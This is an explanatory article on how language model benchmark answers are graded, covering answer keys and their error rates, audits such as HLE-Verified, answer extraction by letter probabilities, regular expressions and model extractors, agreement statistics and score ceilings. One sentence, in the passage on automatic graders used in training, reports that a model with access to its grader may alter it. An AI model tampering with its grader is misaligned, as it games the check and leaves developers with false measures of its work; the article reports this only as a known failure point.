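# Grading language model answers: answer keys, automated graders and written analyses

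## What happens when a model's answer is graded

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence system can do. They put every question to a large language model (a program that learned from text and answers in text), grade the answers, and report the share that are correct as the benchmark score. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and users consult them when they choose one.

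Language models answer in prose rather than by ticking a box, so a grader has to decide which answer the prose gives and whether that answer is right. The grader can be a person, a rule (a short program that searches for a pattern) or a second language model. Researchers call a language model in this role an LLM judge or a verifier, though "model grader" is plainer. The grader's decision on one answer is called the verdict.

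### One item, from question to score

An item is one benchmark question together with its options, if it has any, and the answer that counts as correct. Here is an invented one:

> A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 percent. A month later it cuts the new price by 20 percent. How does the final price compare with the original price?
>
> A. It is the same.
> B. It is 4 percent lower.
> C. It is 4 percent higher.
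> D. It is 20 percent lower.

Before any model sees the item, its author has to work out the right answer. A coat at 100 goes up to 120, 20 percent of 120 is 24, and 96 remains, so the author records B. This entry is the item's reference answer, and all the reference answers in a benchmark form its answer key. Some benchmarks also supply a worked explanation, called the reference solution. The other three options are distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines distractors as plausible-sounding but incorrect choices meant to test misunderstandings. Option A, for example, tests for the mistaken belief that equal percentages cancel.

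The answering model (the one being tested) now receives the question and the options without the key. It is usually told to give some explanation as well as a choice. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from subject experts, requires a response with three fields: an explanation, the chosen answer, and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. On the coat item, a model might write two lines of arithmetic as its explanation and "B" as its answer.

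The next step is answer extraction, which means finding the option or final answer that the model gave in its output. The grader then compares this answer with the reference answer. Phan and colleagues use a model grader for both steps. It receives the question, the full response and the reference answer, and it returns the final answer it found (or "None"), a short piece of reasoning, and a yes or no. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or to argue for any answer other than the reference answer. Because this kind of grader only compares answers, it could grade the coat item without being able to work out a percentage.

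The last step is to average the verdicts. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the whole chain in a few symbols. An item consists of a question q, a set of options C and a keyed answer a. The model f produces a text t = f(q, C). An extraction method s turns the text into a chosen option, ĉ = s(t). The item scores 1 if ĉ = a and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy over N items is the mean:

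Acc(f, s) = (1/N) × (number of items for which ĉ = a)

The accuracy depends on s as well as f. Two laboratories can run the same model, get identical texts, and still report different scores because they read the texts differently. The formula assumes that the keyed answer a is correct.

### Three points of failure

A wrong verdict is either a false acceptance, where the grader marks a wrong answer correct, or a false rejection, where it marks a correct answer wrong. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. With the coat item, either error can occur at three points in the chain.

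The answer key may be wrong. Suppose the author fell for the distractor and recorded A. Even a flawless grader will then reject the answer B from a model that does the arithmetic correctly, and give the point to a model that makes the author's mistake. Later steps are unlikely to catch the error, especially if the grader is told not to solve the problem. Such errors occur even in the keys of benchmarks that experts have reviewed.

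The grader may misread which option the model chose. For example, the key may be B and the model may write, "At first sight the answer is A, because the percentages seem to cancel. But 120 less 24 is 96, so I choose B." A rule that searches for "answer is" and takes the next letter will extract A, causing a false rejection. *Macaron* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual and multicultural reasoning, has a category for this error, "correct but mis-scored", separate from empty outputs and outputs in which no letter could be found. The same rule can also accept a wrong answer. If the model writes "one might think the answer is B, but the changes cancel, so I choose A", the rule extracts B and marks the response correct.

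Some outputs don't contain a single choice. Molfese and colleagues let their human annotators label a response as having no valid answer, but required them to give a reason. The model's reasoning might support one option while its last line names another. The letter might belong to one option and the words to another, as in "C. It is 4 percent lower". The model might also refuse, write something irrelevant, or reach its length limit before answering. Some grading schemes count all these cases as wrong, and others have a separate verdict for invalid or unattempted answers.

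Errors may also occur when the model's answer is compared with the key. They are unlikely when both are single letters, but more likely when the model answers in words or the benchmark offers no options. "The coat now costs 96 percent of its first price" means the same as option B, yet a program that looks for the string "4 percent lower" rejects it. "The price has changed by 4 percent" fits both B and C, and a lenient grader may accept it.

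People who write grading instructions try to settle such cases beforehand. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which covers questions whose answers are taken word for word from a given text, tells human annotators to accept an answer that matches the reference or is a valid alternative, such as another correct way of writing a name. The more detailed instructions in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) have the grader accept algebraic, notational and semantic equivalence, and reject refusals, incomplete answers and answers that offer incompatible alternatives. Phan and colleagues allow a small margin of error on numerical problems but otherwise mark any ambiguous answer incorrect, so the vague answer about a 4 percent change would fail.

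*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys automatic graders that supply the reward signal when developers train a model. It locates errors at much the same three points and adds a fourth that arises in training, when a model with access to its grader or the grader's surroundings may alter them.

False acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it, so the two partly cancel in the average, and a score can be nearly right even when many of the verdicts are wrong. It therefore helps to report the two error rates separately, each with its own denominator. Gupta and Joshi define the false acceptance rate as the share of incorrect responses that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate as the share of correct responses that it fails. Errors can also cancel within one item. If the correct answer is B but the key has A, a model that answers B still gets the point when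 the rule wrongly records its answer as A.

### Matching the key, being true, being well reasoned

Discussions of grading often mix up three questions: whether the answer matches the key, whether it is true, and whether the model reached it by sound reasoning. The chain described above checks only whether the answer matches the key.

Matching the key shows that an answer is correct only if the key is right. A test of a grader can therefore miss errors that come from the key. Suppose people label a set of answers using the faulty key, and a machine grades the same set with the same key. Both mark B wrong on the coat item, and because their grades agree throughout, the test records no error.

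An answer can match the key and be true even when the reasoning behind it is unsound, as in this example: "Raising 100 by 20 percent gives 120. Twenty percent of 120 is 26. Subtracting 26 from 120 leaves 96. Answer: B." The working contains two errors that cancel out. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) name memorisation and lucky guessing as two other ways to reach a correct answer without a valid argument. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

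Because a grader can't identify such cases from the final answer alone, Yeadon and colleagues give each solution two independent labels. One records whether the final answer is correct, and the other records the first numbered step that contains an error. A step contains an error if it makes a false statement about the question, the science or mathematics behind it, or an earlier part of the solution. Under this definition, a model can try an approach, find it inadequate and drop it without making an error, as long as it states nothing false along the way. Omitting a proof is not an error either. In the coat answer, the first error is the claim that 20 percent of 120 is 26.

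A grader is right to pass that answer if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the final answer is correct. If it is supposed to measure valid reasoning, the pass is a false acceptance, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

A model can also give a wrong answer with a correct justification. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a question asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The selected answer is "fuel", but the justification explains that all three are forms of energy. Under the instructions in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, this output fails because a correct argument elsewhere does not make up for a wrong selected answer. The annotators of Molfese and colleagues would have called it invalid because the reasoning and the choice conflict. Balepur and colleagues see room for partial credit when a strong explanation accompanies a wrong choice, but they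 propose this for subjective questions, and the energy question is not subjective. For a question with one right answer, failing the output seems the most defensible choice, because the person who asked would have been given "fuel" as the answer. The score then counts slips in stating the answer together with gaps in knowledge.

### Measuring agreement between two graders

The usual way to test an automatic grader is to have a person grade the same answers and compare the verdicts. Suppose a human and a machine each grade 100 answers, with these results:

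| | Machine passes | Machine fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Human fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The human and the machine agree on 60 + 25 = 85 of the 100 answers, an observed agreement of 0.85. That figure overstates how well the machine grades, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree regardless of what the answers contain. A machine that passed all 100 answers without reading them would agree with this human on 70.

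Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if their verdicts were independent and each passed answers at the rate in the table. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, and both would fail it with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.29 / 0.44, or about 0.66.

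A derivation in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* expresses the same idea in counts. Chance would supply 56 of the 85 agreements, which leaves 29. Kappa is those 29 agreements divided by the 44 answers on which chance would not have produced one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The machine that passes everything scores 0, since its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 0.70.

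Kappa treats the two graders alike, so it cannot show which of them is right or whether the machine is too strict or too lenient. If the human verdicts are correct, the machine has falsely rejected 10 of the 70 correct answers (14 percent) and falsely accepted 5 of the 30 wrong ones (17 percent), and it reports a score of 65 when the true score is 70. If the 10 and the 5 in the table were swapped, kappa would be the same, but the machine would report a score 5 points too high. Kappa also varies with the proportion of correct answers in the sample, so values from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

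### Why ask for a written analysis

Grading would be simpler if models returned only a letter, but developers and evaluators have three reasons to ask for more.

One purpose of the written analysis is to make the answer more accurate. Yeadon and colleagues say that models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the model can use the figures 120, 24 and 96 from its analysis when it names an option. This can only help if the analysis comes before the answer, as it does in the format Phan and colleagues prescribe.

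An explanation also helps a reader check the answer. A reader can confirm each step in a few seconds from the three figures, but has to solve the problem again if the response is only "B". An explanation's verifiability is how much it helps a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The reader can also be a second model. Graders write analyses too, such as the reasoning field in the form for *Humanity's Last Exam*, and a person can use these to audit a verdict.

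Evaluators may also want to know how the model arrived at its answer. Balepur and colleagues compare this to mathematics teachers asking pupils to show their work, which helps verify understanding and diagnose misconceptions. Two models may both choose A on the coat item, one because it treats the percentages as cancelling and the other because it makes a subtraction error, and an evaluator can distinguish them only by reading their analyses. This works only if the analyses are faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the answers. Balepur and colleagues caution that an explanation may not match the model's true reasoning even when the answer is right. A model whose training data included the coat item could recall "B" and still write out the arithmetic. A reader could check every line and find it valid, even though the model had not used it to get the answer.

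## How the answer key is made and how often it is wrong

An answer key starts with a person who writes a question and records an answer. How the question and answer are then checked varies widely. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, surveyed 39 multiple-choice benchmarks and found no report of quality control for 23 percent of them.

### Writers, validators and adjudicators

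The usual safeguard is a validator, a second person who checks the writer's answer. Some validators read the question and the recorded answer together and judge whether the answer looks right. Others work out their own answer first, which takes longer but catches more errors, because a plausible wrong answer can persuade someone who sees it first. For *GPQA*, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions (Rein and colleagues, 2024), two other experts in the field answered each question before they saw the writer's answer.

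If several people answer the same question, the benchmark's makers have to settle on one answer. A majority vote is the cheapest way. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

In practice the errors are often related. People who get the coat item wrong mostly choose the same distractor, so three annotators could all record A. An adjudicator can do better by reading the reasons for conflicting answers before deciding between them. In a small team the annotators may do this themselves. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked FOLIO, a benchmark that pairs English sentences with translations into formal logic. Each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. In 9.1 percent of cases they disagreed about whether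 the recorded formula was correct, and they discussed each of these until they agreed.

### How Humanity's Last Exam got its key

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam through an open competition. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Each contributor supplied a question, a reference answer and a reference solution.

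The makers first tested every submitted question on several of the strongest models of the time and kept only those that the models failed. Phan and colleagues counted more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and helped the writers improve them. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose which questions to include. Because many questions were so specialised, Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a whole solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Scale AI says that the makers later removed questions that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them from a backup pool.

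Filtering questions by whether models fail them, before human review, raises the share of wrong keys. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key appears to fail it, so the question is kept. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key and that the models can correctly answer 80 percent of all the questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 questions with correct keys, leaving 190, but removes hardly any of the 50 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent (50 of 240) before a human reviewer sees anything. Any filter that keeps the questions models "fail" will concentrate errors, so the human review that follows has to be correspondingly strict.

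### Two audits, two years apart

Older benchmarks contain errors too. The best-known estimate is for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) estimates that 6.49 percent of its questions contain an error, based on a sample that experts re-annotated and that was released as MMLU-Redux. Error rates varied widely by subject, and in virology 57 percent of the questions examined had an error.

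For Humanity's Last Exam the figures are higher. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The most thorough audit so far is by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, who went through all 2,500 items. They checked three parts of each item separately:

- the problem, which must be consistent and specific enough to have a definite answer;
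- the final answer, which must be correct for the problem as stated, including its units and format;
- the reference solution, which must be sound and must lead to the recorded answer.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each part. Several frontier models also attempted each item eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted an item only if they had positive reasons to think the problem and the answer were right, not just because they knew of no fault. They passed 668 items unchanged.

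The second stage dealt with items that looked faulty but repairable. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, fixing the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. They could correct an item but not change what it tested. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed in the release, labelled "uncertain" because settling them would have needed unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the teams lacked.

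Some of the errors are plain mistakes. One key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy (paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye) in the wrong part of the brainstem. Others are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the fraction of proposals the target accepts when both models are the same. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can round the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original answer was reasonable for real hardware, but the question was meant to test the algorithm.

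The reference solutions were the least reliable part. Among the items that did not pass the first stage, most of the problems and about half of the answers were valid, but more solutions were invalid than valid. In mathematics, 59.6 percent of these items had valid answers and 65.9 percent had invalid solutions, so at least a quarter must have a valid answer with an invalid solution. This does not affect ordinary scoring, which uses only the problem and the answer, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who grades a model's reasoning against the solutions. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly marked doubtful parts "uncertain", meaning they could not decide, rather than invalid.

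Zhai and colleagues then scored eight models with the old and the new versions. The gains were about 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose problem or answer they had changed. These are the results for seven of the models, in percent, on items without images:

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
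|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

Dividing the overall gain by the gain on items whose problem or answer was revised gives a rough estimate of those items' share of the benchmark, assuming the whole gain comes from them. For GPT-5.2 this share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 0.26, and for the other six models it ranges from 0.24 to 0.29. About a quarter of the scored items therefore had a fault that could affect the score, and any further faults among the uncertain items would add to that. The total of 1,143 revisions would overstate the number of such items, because it includes items where only the solution changed.

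### Did the models help to write their own key?

Zhai and colleagues used frontier models in these repairs and then scored frontier models on the result. In the first stage, an item that several strong models consistently failed could go back to the experts for review. In the second, one model proposed a corrected answer based on the item and earlier model responses, and another model chose among the candidates or rejected them all. If an expert who was unsure about a hard item leaned towards the answer that the models kept giving, the new key would shift towards the models' answers, and similar models would gain points even where they were wrong.

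Zhai and colleagues guarded against this by leaving every final decision to experts and not accepting agreement among models as proof. The scores can't show how well that worked. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43 percent of the changed items right but only 29 percent of the corrected benchmark as a whole, so the repaired items are easier for it than the others. The original filter would explain this, since it let in easy questions with wrong keys, but repairs that were biased towards model answers would explain it equally well. Asking experts who had seen no model output to repair a sample of the same items could separate the two explanations. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but there is no sign that it favoured them, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points, much like the other models.

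A second audit supports the claim that many items are faulty, though its headline figure needs careful interpretation. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physics professors and their research groups to check six benchmarks. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they examined the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong at every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing those 86 questions raised the model's score from 47.3 percent on 202 questions to 78.7 percent on the remaining 116.

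Dropping questions that a model fails always raises its score. A score of 47.3 percent on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, and 96 out of 116 would be 82 percent, so the smaller denominator accounts for the entire rise. The result therefore depends on whether the 86 dropped questions were faulty, and the reviewers could see the model's responses when they judged this. If they were right, at least 86 of the 202 questions, or 43 percent, had a defect. That is well above the overall estimate of a quarter, but Zhai and colleagues also found some of their largest gains in physics.

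Many of the physics defects were missing assumptions. One problem in CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, asked for the energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places. It did not specify which of two standard ways of writing the spin operators to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Even a model that made no mistakes would have to guess which one was used in the answer key.

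### Screening large benchmarks

Few teams can afford to have experts read thousands of questions, so several groups have looked for ways to decide which ones to read first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark can reveal about a model's ability, they show, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

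P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives a more able model a better chance on every item. Scores on any item should therefore correlate positively, across models, with scores on every other item and with the total score. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail breaks this pattern, and a wrong key is one obvious explanation.

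The team computed each item's average correlation with the others and gave the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks to expert reviewers. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84 percent of the 50 had a real flaw. In a Thai exam, for example, one question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but the software that scanned the exam had misread the Thai numeral for 7 as a 3, which left no correct option. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that another team had already cleaned, the reviewers found 16 more invalid questions.

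The 84 percent comes from the most suspicious items and counts faults in the grader as well as wrong keys, so it is not a rate of wrong keys. For one GSM8K problem, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid, more than nine in ten of them because of grading problems.

The method also needs results from many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make the same mistakes. They acknowledge that a benchmark testing several unrelated skills can contain sound items that correlate negatively. On very hard benchmarks, every model may fail an item, so the results have no variation and no correlation can be computed. Either a wrong key or a question that is too hard can produce this result.

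Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, change the items instead. They replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, so that the keyed answer should stand out. A person then reviews the items that models still get wrong. The substitution itself causes some of these failures, so the test only helps decide which items to review first. Brunello and colleagues ask a language model directly whether each recorded logical formula is right. One model wrongly rejected only about 3 percent of the correct formulas, which made its rejections a good guide to errors. By reviewing the rejected formulas first, people could bring FOLIO to 90 percent correct after reading fewer than 20 percent of the items, compared with over 76 percent without guidance.

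Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues built BenchMarker, a tool that uses language models to find flawed multiple-choice questions. It checks whether a question already appears online, whether the options give the answer away, and whether the question breaks any of 19 rules that educators use for writing exams, such as being clear and having plausible wrong options and a single best answer. The models' judgments agreed only moderately with human labels, so the results are better for comparing benchmarks than for judging individual questions.

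A badly written question can still have a correct key, but bad writing also affects scores. Balepur and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Ten models averaged 75 percent on items that broke two or more writing rules and 83 percent on the others. Removing the flawed items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing items at random did. Questions from student exams had far fewer writing flaws than questions written by crowdworkers or generated by programs.

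The same audit suggests caution about repairs. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, includes extra distractors written by a language model. According to BenchMarker, the share of items with a "wrong" option that is actually correct rose from 10 to 22 percent. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Scores fell as intended, but on items like this one they fell because models had to choose between two correct answers. Asking models to rewrite flawed questions also worked poorly. Three models tried this on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each introduced a new writing error in more than half of the items.

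### Reviewing the items where a strong model disagrees

The simplest way to find wrong keys is to read the questions where a strong model disagrees with the key. This has become much more productive as models have improved. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. A model that is right half the time will miss about 470 of the 940 questions with correct keys, so only about one in nine of its disagreements will involve a wrong key. A model that is right 98 percent of the time will miss about 19 of those 940, so roughly three in four of its disagreements will involve a wrong key.

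In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which specialists had supplied with their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with access to search and programming tools, at first seemed to have made errors in several of them. When the team went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. In every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and the model finished with 49 correct out of 50. The team also had to change the key to accept more answers for two problems that did not fully specify their conventions.

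These problems came from active researchers working in their own specialities, so even very good experts can't guarantee a correct key on the first attempt. The check would also have missed any mistake that a specialist and the model shared, because their answers would have matched. Such mistakes are a real possibility, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) used the same approach on a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. Zhang checked questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and changed 106 entries. In 26 of them the recorded answer was wrong. One gave the change in a company's returns allowance as 60.3 percent, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the answer should have been −60.3 percent. In 14 others the key was "not answerable" although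 the document contained the answer. Ten questions were about a document missing from the collection because a different file had its name.

Zhang says that the key's overall error rate is still unmeasured and warns against taking it to be 106 / 1,082, or about 10 percent. Suppose a model disagrees with the key on 200 of 1,000 items, and reviewers find that the key is wrong on 60 of those. The error rate among the disagreements is 30 percent, but these are the items where errors are most likely. Dividing 60 by 1,000 gives 6 percent, which is only a minimum because nobody has checked the other 800 items. If the key and the model both say A on the coat item, for example, the item never reaches a reviewer. To estimate the overall rate, the reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the 800.

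Corrections found in this way also favour the model whose answers prompted them. If a rival model was right on another item with a wrong key, the key stays wrong unless the first model also disagreed with it.

Only a full or random audit avoids these problems. Brunello and colleagues read all 275 items in one part of FOLIO and found a wrong formula in 42.5 percent of them. Ansari and colleagues reviewed CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, and repaired 29 and discarded one. Both sets are small and technical, so neither result is strong evidence about benchmarks in general.

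### The ceiling on scores

Key errors limit how high a score can go. Let r be the share of items with a wrong key, and let p be the share of all items that a model truly answers correctly. Assume that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard items, and let c be the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. Then

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p) × r × c

If a fraction r of the answer keys are wrong, a model that is always right (p = 1) scores 1 − r, unless the grader overrules the key. For example, it scores 80 percent when 20 percent of the keys are wrong.

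Weak models lose far fewer points than strong ones. If c is close to zero, as it is for open questions with many possible wrong answers, a model with a true accuracy of 8 percent scores 6.4 and loses less than 2 points, while a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 76 and loses 19. The gaps between models also shrink, so two models with true accuracies of 85 and 95 percent score 68 and 76. A bad key may therefore go largely unnoticed when a benchmark is new and become a serious problem as models approach the top.

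The FOLIO audit fits this pattern. The strongest of three models gained 23 points from the corrected key, and the other two gained 11 and 13. HLE-Verified is an exception, as DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more than Gemini 3 Pro although it had started 15 points lower. This is probably because the repaired items were about equally easy for all the models, contrary to the assumption about difficulty, so the weaker models had just as much to gain.

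A model can score above the ceiling of 1 − r because some faults raise scores. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for errors in a Korean benchmark built from exam questions, and it flagged 7.66 percent of the test items. Models scored lower on most kinds of faulty item but higher on questions that gave away the answer. A model whose training data included the key can also exceed the ceiling by repeating the key's mistakes.

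MMLU has an error rate of 6.5 percent, so the ceiling on scores is about 93.5 percent. Models already score above 90 percent on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Most of the gap between their scores and 100 percent may therefore come from errors in the benchmark.

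The original Humanity's Last Exam now seems to be in a similar position. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If about a quarter of the items have a faulty problem or answer, a model that made no mistakes would score around 75 percent. The ceiling could be a few points higher, since models scored 8 to 20 percent on the faulty items even before the repairs. It could be lower, depending on how many of the 689 uncertain items are wrong. The estimate of a quarter comes from items without images, so it may not hold for the whole benchmark.

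A model that scores 74 percent may be able to answer nearly all the sound questions. It may also have gained some points by matching wrong keys, from its training data or through its tools, in which case more of the points it lost were for real mistakes. Readers can't tell which is true from the score alone, and a lead of two or three points over another model at this level is weak evidence of greater ability.

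The benchmark's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 of the 2,500 questions. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it. If 2 percent of the answers in the new key are wrong, the highest score to expect is 98 percent, which leaves the model about 30 points to gain, compared with 17 if 15 percent are wrong. Experts could find out which error rate is closer by checking a random sample of the 1,000 questions, including those that models already get right.

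## How the chosen option is read from the output

A correct answer key only helps if the grader can tell which option the model chose. Graders do this by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, by searching the text for set phrases, or by asking a second model to read it. These methods can disagree about the same output. Take a slightly longer version of the earlier answer to the coat item, whose key is B:

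> At first sight the answer is A because the percentages seem to cancel. But 20 percent of 120 is 24, and 120 minus 24 is 96. The final price is 4 percent lower, so I choose B.

Any attentive person would read this as B.

### Comparing the probabilities of the letters

A language model writes in small units called tokens. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To use these probabilities, the grader gives the model the question and the options, adds the word "Answer:", and looks up how probable each option letter is at that point. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice:

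ĉ = argmax over c in C of P(c | q, C, "Answer:")

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.24, B 0.20, C 0.02 and D 0.04. The other 0.50 goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as "The". Molfese and colleagues rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, which here gives A 0.48 and B 0.40. The grader records A, the option with the highest probability (the "argmax"), and marks the item wrong because A does not match the answer key.

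This method takes the probabilities before the model has written anything, so the arithmetic that leads to B in the written answer above can't affect the result. It is fast and always returns a letter, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *Macaron* therefore scores open-weight models (those anyone can download) by probabilities and has the other models write their answer in a structured last line. The two groups' scores are harder to compare because only the second group can reason before answering.

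How much the method lowers measured accuracy depends on the set-up. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models with a similar method, which appends each candidate answer to the question and picks the most probable one. The models averaged 39.9 percent on MMLU this way, and 62.0 percent when they could reason before writing a final answer. The lack of reasoning seems to explain little of this gap, since the models still scored 59.4 percent when told to write only the final answer. Most of the 22 points apparently come from a mismatch between the most probable candidate answer and the answer the model writes. Molfese and colleagues found much smaller differences. When they gave eight models the question without a required format, letter probabilities and a model extractor produced accuracies within 2.3 points of each other on MMLU-Redux.

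### Searching for a pattern

Pattern matching works on the written answer. The patterns are regular expressions, a compact notation for describing pieces of text. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, list the ones in the standard code for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The code tries them in this order:

- `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` finds "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, with or without brackets.
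- `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])` finds "Answer:" or "answer:" followed by such a letter.
- `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)` finds the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone.

If all three fail, the code picks an option at random.

On the coat output, the first pattern finds A, and the search stops before the third pattern can find B. The third pattern can also pick the wrong letter. It reads "B, I think" at the end of an output as I, because the pronoun is also one of the ten option letters. Molfese and colleagues use a list of 18 patterns and take the first match. Their list would also return A on the coat output, because one of its patterns accepts any "is" followed by a single letter.

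A common remedy is to ask the model to put its answer in a marked place, then search the output from the end. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) has models put their answer in a mathematical formatting box and checks the boxes from last to first, so that a later conclusion takes precedence over an early guess. If there is no valid box, the program takes the last answer word in the text. This can misread the answer if the model keeps writing after giving it. With option letters, for example, "I choose B, although many people would pick A" would be read as A.

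### Asking a model to read the answer

A model extractor receives the question, the options and the whole output, and returns the option the answering model chose. On the coat output it should return B, because it can detect that the second sentence overturns the first. It doesn't need the answer key.

The best-known extractors come from *xFinder* (2024), which trained small language models on examples that each contained a question, an output and the answer to extract. One model, with about 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), extracted between 93 and 98 percent of answers correctly, depending on the type of question. Another, with 8 billion parameters, did about equally well. The models can also return "[No valid answer]" when an output doesn't give one final choice.

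General-purpose models can do the same job. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports a check of 100 extractions by one such model. GPT-4o flagged five as doubtful, and a person who reviewed these found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the answering model had changed part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change. The reported accuracy is therefore 98 to 99 percent, but this is probably a little high because the person read only ten of the 95 extractions that GPT-4o had not flagged. Any errors in the other 85 went uncounted.

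### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three methods. They gave MMLU-Redux questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of prompt. One gave only the question and options, another asked for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, a third asked for the letter alone in that format, and a fourth included five worked examples. Four doctoral students read 1,000 of the outputs and recorded the chosen option, without seeing the answer key or the model's name. All four read the same 200 outputs to measure their agreement, and their average kappa was 0.985.

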